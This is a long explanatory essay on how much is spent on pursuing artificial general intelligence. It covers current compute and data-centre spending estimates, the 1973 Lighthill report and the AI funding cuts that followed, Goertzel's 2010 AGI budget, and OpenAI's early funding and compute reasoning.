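# How much should be spent on reaching artificial general intelligence, and how funders and researchers have argued about it

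## What counts as spending on AGI, and how much is being spent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both name it as their goal. They are among the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Funders and researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much to spend on building AGI, and their proposed budgets range from $25 million in total to $25 trillion in a single year. The range is wide partly because people disagree about technology and risk, and partly because they count different things as AGI spending or use a figure for one kind of spending as if it described another.

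### Definitions and the price

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this definition however much data, processing power and engineering went into preparing it for each job. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what its makers built in and how much practice it had. He objected to measuring skill alone because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as they want.

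The two definitions imply very different levels of spending. To meet the Charter's definition, a developer has to cover thousands of occupations, and perhaps build robots as well, since plenty of valuable work is physical. The system also has to be affordable to run, because one that reasons as well as a good engineer but costs $5,000 an hour wouldn't displace much paid work. Money helps with all of this. Under Chollet's measure, a small team with a new idea could in principle succeed cheaply, and a developer who spent billions on extra practice would gain less from it, because the practice counts against the score.

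In public argument the term is often looser than either. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mocle (2025) describes AGI as a system "capable of rivaling human thinking", which is too vague to price. Mocle is deputy director of Open MIC, a nonprofit that presses technology companies on accountability. Her main charge is that AGI serves as a marketing tool and investment pitch for companies selling generative AI, the models that produce text and images. Even if she is wrong about their motives, spending on AGI is hard to count, because investors may fund a company for AGI and the company may then spend much of the money on running a chatbot.

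### Research budgets and compute bills

The narrowest measure of spending on AGI is a developer's research budget. It covers capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which is meant to keep them from causing serious harm. Safety research includes alignment, which tries to make systems act as intended. The largest item is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

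Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests (inference) and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch calls these estimates "somewhat speculative", and the total of $9.7 billion now looks low. Reuters later saw Anthropic's prospectus, which, according to Peck (2026) in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, showed revenue of $4.6 billion for the year and an operating loss of nearly twice that. This implies costs of around $13 billion. Two smaller Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, have firmer numbers because they had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Research compute made up 45% of Minimax's costs over the first nine months of 2025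 and 59% of Z.ai's over the first half. None of these breakdowns has a separate line for safety.

A developer's total spending on compute is larger than its spending on compute for research, since the total also covers inference. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. In the most recent estimate for Anthropic, from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) by Josh You of Epoch AI, the company spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, or just under $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Two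 more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual rate to about $640 billion, so the trend can't continue much longer without reaching the limit of what the whole industry can build.

Only part of such a bill pays for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. That would put research at roughly $8 billion of the reported $16 billion. In 2024 the research share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a finished model. A headline figure for the cost of training a model therefore leaves out most of the research behind that model.

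### Capital spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The hardware's owners report the much larger figures for capital spending, meaning money spent in a given year on lasting assets. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists these assets as data centres, power infrastructure, cooling systems, network equipment and specialised chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as 800,000 American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

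Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, according to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. The Financial Times expects them to spend another $745 billion in 2026. Meta's own forecast for the year is $130 billion to $145 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) includes Oracle and gives a 2026 total of more than $750 billion, up 67% on the year before, which implies that the five companies spent about $450 billion in 2025. The difference between the two 2026 totals leaves almost nothing for Oracle, which is in the middle of a large building programme, so such forecasts are probably accurate only to within tens of billions of dollars.

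Adding the developers' compute bills to this total would count some spending twice. When Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, the same machines appear first in Microsoft's capital spending and then each year in OpenAI's compute bill. Developers also rent from each other. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1, and Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, so xAI's past capital spending now also shows up in Anthropic's running costs.

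### Spending commitments

The largest figures are for spending commitments, which are contracts or pledges to spend in future years. Stanciuc (2026) reports an October 2026 Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. Leases that have not yet started make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders make up $1.9 trillion.

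The total counts multi-year commitments in full, so it is not an annual budget. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and a 30-year lease worth $30 billion would add $30 billion to the total when signed but cost $1 billion a year. The companies also report their commitments in different ways, and some of the money isn't for data centres. Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments, for instance, include content deals. Bloomberg's July count of about $2.4 trillion left out Oracle, so the rise since then is smaller than it looks.

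A second count, by the bank Morgan Stanley, is of similar size. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), it found that seven companies, including Nvidia, have roughly $3 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets, on top of $770 billion of debt and leases recorded on them. The two counts can't be added to make $6 trillion, because they cover some of the same companies. The same caution applies to the developers' own pledges. Anthropic has disclosed $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Much of that money will presumably go as rent to cloud companies that are signing leases and ordering chips to serve Anthropic.

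### The comparison with railways and electrification

Writers usually convey the scale of the spending by comparing it with earlier building booms. Peck cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, presented at the Brookings Institution in September 2026, that the AI buildout will require $10.3 trillion of infrastructure investment through 2032. That is 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railways, highways, telecom networks or electric grid when it was building them. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the earlier shares at 2.2% for railways, 1.1% for telecom and 0.5% for electrification.

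Two things weaken the comparison. Parekh labels the percentages as peaks, while the chart in Axios presents them as yearly averages, and the two differ a good deal when spending is as uneven as it was in the railway boom. More important, the figures for railways and electrification are for money actually spent, whereas most of the $10.3 trillion is a forecast. Parekh also reports that new AI borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, which is a reason to doubt that all the forecast spending will happen. Still, current spending is close to the forecast average. Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP.

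### How much of the money is for AGI

At the end of 2025, companies trying to build AGI held less than half of the computing power that this money had bought. Epoch estimates compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) that would deliver the same performance. Its estimates for the five largest frontier developers in December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
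|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. The five developers used 38% of the running chips if installation takes three months, which would put about 16 million in operation, or 51% if it takes six months, which would put 12 million in operation. Epoch thinks the five probably had less than half.

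For the rest, Epoch lists smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and systems for image generation, biology and robotics. A great deal goes to recommender systems, which pick the posts and advertisements people see. Meta owned around a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's compute went to recommendations. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and business users of Google's own models.

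The frontier developers also use a large share of their compute for inference. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, and installation takes three months, their research used about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This rough estimate can't simply be applied to the $745 billion because, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, some capital spending goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some on maintaining existing systems.

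One could also fairly object that the cost of serving customers should count as spending on AGI, because chips that answer customers' questions this month can train a model the next, and the income from those customers pays for research. But the same reasoning would count Google's spending on search advertising, a business that has paid for DeepMind's research for years, and nobody includes that. Spending on research compute and staff gives a lower bound for what developers spend on getting to AGI, and total capital spending gives an upper bound that is certainly too high. The gap between them is wide, and the companies publish too little for outsiders to narrow it much.

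The developers' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. In a simple example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Supply may be growing more slowly than the example assumes, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year. Once the developers have most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the whole industry does the same. Epoch calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which it thinks is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

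### Cost, private return and public interest

Arguments about whether these sums are too large or too small tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

Forecasters can estimate what AGI will cost without taking a view on whether anyone should pay for it. Their estimates depend on how they define AGI, how reliably more compute produces better systems, and how fast chips and methods improve.

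What a company should spend depends on what it can expect to earn and on what its rivals are doing. Even an affordable AGI project could be a bad investment if competitors could copy the result within months and drive the price down. A cloud company can profit from a data centre even if AGI never arrives, provided customers keep renting the machines.

How much society should want spent also depends on externalities, the benefits and harms to people other than those who decide to spend. A cure that AI helps to find would benefit patients who never paid an AI developer. The harms include lost jobs, pollution from power plants and, at the extreme, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Companies left to themselves will probably spend too little if the outside benefits are larger than the outside harms, and too much if the harms are larger.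 The $745 billion reflects what four companies expect to be worth spending for their own benefit, and their accounts don't include these outside benefits or harms.

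## Why did early government funders lose faith in general AI research?

In the 1960s and 1970s governments paid for much of the world's AI research, so officials had to judge what the public would get for the money. The fullest argument about this took place in Britain, where the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Bushell (2025) reports in *Brain boxes* that the council doubted whether British AI researchers were delivering the results they had promised. Meanwhile, the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were asking for expensive American computers.

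The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day, £491.40 in all. He finished in July 1972, and the SRC published his survey in April 1973 together with several replies. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole exchange.

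### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, intended to help biologists and psychologists. The B in category B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" between A and C.

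A robot in his sense was any device or program, with or without a body, that mimicked human abilities, such as using language or solving common-sense problems, without doing a useful job. Chess programs counted, and so did programs that moved imaginary blocks around a table. Category B also included the search for a general-purpose problem solver, so it was the closest category in his scheme to AGI research.

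Lighthill thought that funders could judge A and C by their own clear aims. Automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, and models of the brain had to teach biologists or psychologists something. He saw no comparable aim for B. He argued that B was justified mainly by what it contributed to A and C, and he thought it had contributed little in 25 years. Without B to connect them, A and C had so little in common that a funder could treat them as separate subjects.

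Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that must choose among *n* options at each of *r* steps faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences. With ten options per step, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a million million, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programmers got round this by supplying heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first. Lighthill regarded the need for them as a serious setback for the more ambitious kind of AI, because the intelligence in the heuristics came from people.

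There was plenty of evidence for his view at the time. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, did well because its makers had built extensive knowledge of chemistry into it. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem had always been disappointing. Chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club, even though computer manufacturers had spent heavily on them for publicity. Meanwhile, conventional engineers had built an automatic system that landed aircraft better than human pilots did.

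He did praise one piece of work in category B, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on a table. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to converse slowly about that tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend it to a much larger one.

Lighthill also wrote that American researchers often got their money from military agencies and avoided disagreeing in public, in the hope of enlarging the total budget for science. He thought this caused waste that a poorer country like Britain couldn't afford. He refused to base any present decision on speculation about what might happen after 2000. He liked projects such as a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly.

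### The case for studying intelligence itself

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, replied that B should stand for "basic" research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were economical or used by any animal. He thought robots were useful for this because a machine that takes its input straight from the world exposes problems that people solve without noticing. Researchers hadn't realised how messy camera images were, for example, until they tried to make machines interpret them. Researchers in category A would rarely make such discoveries, since they were under pressure to produce something practical.

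Sutherland was cautious about spending, though. He thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of, say, £1 million at once. He proposed sending young scientists to America, buying a PDP-10 (the computer most American AI researchers used) and supporting a few able people generously for five to seven years.

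Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, wanted a larger effort. He compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics links aircraft design to the study of bird flight, and engineers use wind tunnels to test its theories. In the same way, he argued, Lighthill's categories A (advanced automation) and C (computer-based study of the nervous system) needed a shared theory of intelligence, and robots were equipment for testing it. He added that American spending was at least twenty times Britain's, and complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans.

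Two other respondents were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, pointed out that many of the programming techniques credited to AI had also come from elsewhere, so they weren't by-products that could justify category B. He thought it would be disastrous either to stop funding AI or to give it "privileged access to the money tap". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, argued that AI was valuable mainly for what it revealed about human thought, and coined the term "cognitive science" for that work. But he had some sympathy with Sutherland's version of B, because problems such as reading bad handwriting and choosing a chess strategy seemed to call on the same general skill.

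The best-known American reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had named the field. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that the three categories left out the study of the structure of information and problem solving, independent of any application and of how animals or people do it. He thought this was, or should have been, the field's main scientific work. He argued that a method depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

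McCarthy also used chess to show what experiments could teach. Lighthill had attributed a program's skill to its formula for scoring positions, and early programmers had assumed the same, but experience showed that programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to reduce it.

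In the same review, McCarthy conceded that too many researchers reported getting a computer to do something new without explaining how the program worked or what could be learned from it. McCarthy also wrote that others restricted themselves to theories that suited existing mathematics. Occasionally someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once a programmer supplied the relevant knowledge, and in at least two cases this had led to published predictions that proved wrong. McCarthy judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

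Lighthill and McCarthy debated on television in London in June 1973. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), McCarthy recalled arguing that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. Other researchers carried on and, McCarthy wrote, made considerable advances. The comparison is a good reason not to abandon a science merely because it is slow, but the SRC couldn't use it to decide how much to spend or whether to spend it at Edinburgh.

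Much of the disagreement came down to whether there are general principles of intelligence to discover, a question Needham raised. If there are, funders have reason to pay for research into them even if it helps neither factories nor psychologists for decades. Lighthill suspected that there were few or none. His opponents could point to some theorems about efficient search, but in 1973 they had nothing that would have convinced a sceptic.

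### Did the report cause the cuts?

Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" and says that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. Chilton Computing describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, adds that the collapse of funding drove trained researchers overseas, and that the most gifted tended to leave because they could find jobs most easily.

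Michie points out that the SRC's own computing committee marked machine intelligence for more support after a review in June 1972. Edinburgh's robot project, FREDDY, was nevertheless cancelled in February 1973, two months before the SRC published Lighthill's survey. The public controversy over the survey therefore can't have caused the cancellation, but the survey itself may have, because officials had been circulating it privately since 1972.

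Agar shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, even though it presented the report as independent. He also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. If the council already had doubts and chose a reviewer who was likely to share them, then the report was partly a result of the loss of faith that people later blamed on it. Agar also concludes that Lighthill must have based his categories, directly or indirectly, on a drawing by Michie, and he finds this ironic. In a study of British computing in the 1960s, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a "bridge" marked with a question mark between them.

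Researchers at Edinburgh also quarrelled among themselves over administrative duties and access to computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh by allowing the university to reorganise it while Michie moved to the sidelines. Neither man is an impartial witness, and Michie gave conflicting accounts of Lighthill's visit. His 1973 reply implies that Lighthill never asked to see the robot, but in 1990 he wrote that Lighthill asked to see it and didn't want anyone to operate or explain it.

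In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) gives a plausible explanation of how Lighthill's short survey could have had so much effect. Lam was a former civil servant who had served on a government research board and a jury during the same period. He found that well-meaning people in both groups who had no view of their own were grateful when somebody expressed a strong one. He thought Lighthill's report had the same effect on the scientific establishment, most of whom had never read it. Without the report, he thought, officials would have kept making hesitant and somewhat random decisions about AI.

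### Machine translation and the race with Japan

American agencies had already been through something similar with machine translation. In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists led by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. By the time they reported in 1966, the agencies had spent about $20 million on the field. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It recommended basic research on language and better tools for human translators, but the government sharply cut funding for the field.

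Michie held up ALPAC as the proper way to do a review, since its members knew the subject. Their task was also easier than Lighthill's, because they could compare a specific product with what human translators charged, and nobody could do that for a theory of intelligence. Still, the expert committee and the lone outsider had much the same effect on budgets, so Lighthill's inexperience can't fully explain what happened in Britain.

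Governments started spending again in the 1980s, mainly because of Japan's Fifth Generation project. It began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that would reason using formal logic and converse in ordinary language. It cost the Japanese government roughly $400 million over ten years. The US Department of Defense responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on chips, computer designs and AI software, aiming for machine intelligence within a decade. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million, of which the government paid some £200 million. According to Michie, the programme's officials were still so wary of Lighthill's verdict that they avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and called that part of the work "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

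None of these programmes produced general intelligence. According to Lam, a conference held by the Japanese project in 1988 confirmed that most of its goals would at best take far longer than planned. The American programme met some of its narrower goals, including vehicles that could steer themselves over open country, but in 1987 a new head of the Pentagon office running it severely cut its AI work.

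At a meeting of American AI researchers in 1984, Roger Schank and a colleague, McDermott, warned of an "AI winter", a term based on nuclear winter. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. The term now covers any period of reduced funding and interest, including the 1970s. In July 1990 the Wall Street Journal reported slow growth and big cutbacks among American AI companies. Lam quoted the article when he answered his critics in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*.

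### Did over-promising cause the cuts?

The usual explanation, that researchers promised too much and funders punished them for it, is partly true. In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill respected wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He cited their letters as a reason for distrust. McCarthy, who disagreed with Lighthill about nearly everything else, also wished his colleagues would express their hopes more cautiously.

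But broken promises don't explain very well who cut funding and when. The SRC's computing committee knew about the same failures as Lighthill and still recommended more money. Lighthill allowed that it might be fairer to judge category B by its achievements than by its early hopes, but he concluded that it also failed by its own aims. His deeper objection was that he could see no good purpose for the research, and researchers couldn't have answered that by making more modest predictions.

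Some cuts had little to do with AI. In the early 1970s Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department to support only research with direct military relevance. McCarthy blamed it for pushing American laboratories into short-range projects, and thought Lighthill's report had done little harm outside Britain.

Japan's promises in the 1980s were as extravagant as any from the 1960s and followed two decades of disappointment, yet they persuaded the American and British governments to spend far more than before. This makes the 1980s the hardest period to reconcile with the usual lesson that over-promising led to funding cuts. Over-promising probably did make AI easier to cut, because sceptical officials could point to the promises. But it also brought in much of the money, and cautious researchers might have had smaller budgets all along.

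### What Lighthill got right and wrong

Lam went through Lighthill's survey item by item in 1990 and decided that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. The AI programs that made money by then were expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One, which configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, had taken nearly ten years to develop. Speech recognition still worked only with limited vocabularies. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected. The European Commission was using a system called Systran, although people had to correct its output and the system owed little to AI.

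Lighthill's most important forecast also held up. He reported a widely held view that no highly general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the 20th century, and none did. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 much as he had described, by searching very fast and scoring positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned.

His claims about what was out of reach have proved much less accurate. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using it to read cheques. Machines now transcribe ordinary speech and translate between most major languages. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. This overturned his assumption that the intelligence in a chess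 program has to come from human players. A single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems without separate programming for each.

The bridge between Lighthill's categories also turned out to matter. AlphaZero and the language models are neural networks, a technique that began in category C as a simplified model of nerve cells and is now used for category A tasks. Lam had already noticed computer scientists borrowing the idea in the late 1980s, whereas Lighthill had expected psychology to gain more from the exchange than computing. McCarthy would have given biology less credit, because the methods for training these networks came from mathematics rather than from observing brains. Either way, general research with no immediate application led to the results that Lighthill thought unlikely.

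The SRC could not have had those results by spending more in 1973, because the computers of the time were far too slow and some of the necessary ideas didn't exist. McCarthy thought that reaching human-level performance might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years, and that some of the conceptual advances needed for Japan's goals "couldn't be scheduled with any amount of money". But the council could have paid to keep research going. Sutherland's plan for one good computer and several years of support for a few able researchers would have cost a small fraction of the Alvey Programme. An official reviewer of Alvey's work on knowledge-based systems later counted an estimated 150 to 200 additional academic staff among its gains.

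## How did estimates of the cost of AGI rise from $25 million to billions a year?

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, published a budget of $25 million over five years for making fast progress towards it. This was a small fraction of what the American and British governments had spent on AI programmes in the 1980s. In December 2018 Elon Musk told the founders of OpenAI that they needed billions of dollars a year or should forget it. Between 2010 and 2018, people trying to build AGI came to think that they were shorter of computers than of programmers, and they began to compare their budgets with Google's.

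### A budget for 33 people

Goertzel and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book about CogPrime, a design for a thinking machine he had been refining since about 1996. They were building it in OpenCog, an open-source software framework, and he estimated that about 40% of it existed. Much of that had been built because his company's paying projects needed it, so it wasn't the best starting point for AGI. He believed the computers of the day were fast enough. When enthusiasts asked whether the rest would take a Manhattan Project, he listed the staff he would need.

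| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 |
| Programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines | 5 |
| Robotics team | 5 |
| Builders of a virtual world for software agents | 5 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, documentation manager | 5 |
| Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin, and a business manager | 3 |

He put the average cost of an employee at $130,000 a year including overheads, assuming an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. For 33 people, that comes to $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office brought the total to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. In Silicon Valley he would have needed about $35 million. Moving to Brazil or China would have cut the total only by half, to $13 million, because he would still have had to cover his American staff's expenses at home and their flights. With more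 local staff, he thought he could manage on $10 million. He had earlier estimated $10 million a year for a decade.

The $25 million was meant to pay for an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Terry Winograd's program had handled blocks nearly 40 years before, but Goertzel wanted a system that researchers could keep teaching until it had adult abilities. He thought the toddler might take three to eight years. He had no budget for the later stages, though he guessed they might not take much longer. So even by his own account, $25 million would pay for only a first stage, far short of a system that outperforms people at most valuable work.

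Goertzel had spoken to people who could easily have paid, and many were interested, but he understood why they hesitated. An AI professor at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Ray Kurzweil, one of the field's best-known optimists, expected it in 2029, so even an investor who believed him had no reason to worry about it until about 2025. The book was too long for a donor to read and didn't prove that the design would work, and Goertzel's conference papers were too short to judge it by. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, but he could hardly build one without the funding he was seeking.

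The funders had another good reason to hold back. Goertzel acknowledged that several problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, still had to be solved before the design could become a working system. He budgeted for people to work on them for five years, but allowed nothing for the possibility that one would prove insoluble or that the parts would fail to work together.

### OpenAI's first figures

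In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Musk what he thought of "a Manhattan Project for AI". Altman had decided that nobody could stop the technology and that someone other than Google should develop it first. He wanted to start the project with seven to ten people.

The public can read this exchange because the two men later fell out. OpenAI published some of the founders' messages in two 2024 posts defending itself against Musk, and many more came out as evidence in his lawsuit. Each side chose messages that would help it, some passages are blacked out, and the founders settled much by phone or in person. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* marks the source of each message, so readers can see some of this selection. For instance, a September 2017 message about how much the founders could raise in donations comes from the court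 documents, not OpenAI's posts. Still, the emails are better evidence of what the founders thought at the time than anything they have said since.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, commenting on a draft of the announcement, Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Nothing in the released messages suggests that anyone had worked out either figure from the cost of building AGI. Musk thought the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers, and a billion dollars would impress them more than a hundred million. Donations fell far short of $1 billion. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) put the total at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90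 million from everyone else.

At this stage OpenAI's main expense was salaries. When Altman learned that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to the whole founding team, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. By February 2016 founding researchers were earning $275,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator's startups, but Brockman still worried about losing candidates. One he hoped to hire was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock. Paying Goertzel's 33 people that much would have used up his five-year budget in one year.

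Altman told Musk that month that they would need more than he had budgeted, because of salaries and how fast Musk wanted to grow. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. OpenAI's tax returns show about $13 million in revenue for 2016, when it had 52 employees, and about $33 million for 2017, when it had 99.

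In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, thought talent was the right thing to spend on. Musk had asked why the field was taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts. Sutskever replied that researchers couldn't yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that top people produced such ideas. He thought massive clusters of computers were well worth having, but said they "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell.

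OpenAI was already looking for cheap compute. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of compute over three years for $10 million, provided that OpenAI tried out Microsoft's software and promoted Microsoft's cloud service to other researchers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotion clause and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

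### The compute calculations of 2017

Sutskever had changed his emphasis by June 2017. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a fast and complicated video game, and it kept improving as the team added machines. He told Musk that a laboratory can use compute either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95% of progress to the big, fast experiments. Until recently a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments at once, so a university could keep up with Google. But engineers had now learned to link hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, and could run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. The smallest competitive cluster had therefore grown 10 to 100 times.

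Sutskever developed the argument in July in an email headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that neural networks were among the oldest and simplest ideas in AI and had worked once the hardware was good enough, so slow computers might explain every past failure. He had also noticed that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were trying, and when it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what they are likely to discover. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight run might produce AGI if someone had the right algorithm, which would take another two to four years to find.

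He thought AGI required new ideas as well as compute. The email lists several that were missing, including how a system could apply what it learned about one thing to another and how it could discover causes as a scientist does. In 2016 he had looked to brilliant people for such ideas, but now he thought researchers would find them if they had enough hardware to run the right experiments.

Sutskever immediately wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially, but he saw reason to believe that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020.

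The $10 billion is much harder to assess than the $12 million, which was an engineer's estimate for a known number of chips. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that the founders began calculating in early 2017 how much compute an AGI might need, and realized they would need "billions of dollars per year". It didn't publish the calculation, and none of the released emails contains one. The figures also don't quite agree, because Sutskever's $10 billion was a ceiling on all the hardware ever needed, not an annual cost. OpenAI may have described the founders' 2017 thinking in terms they adopted only a year or two later.

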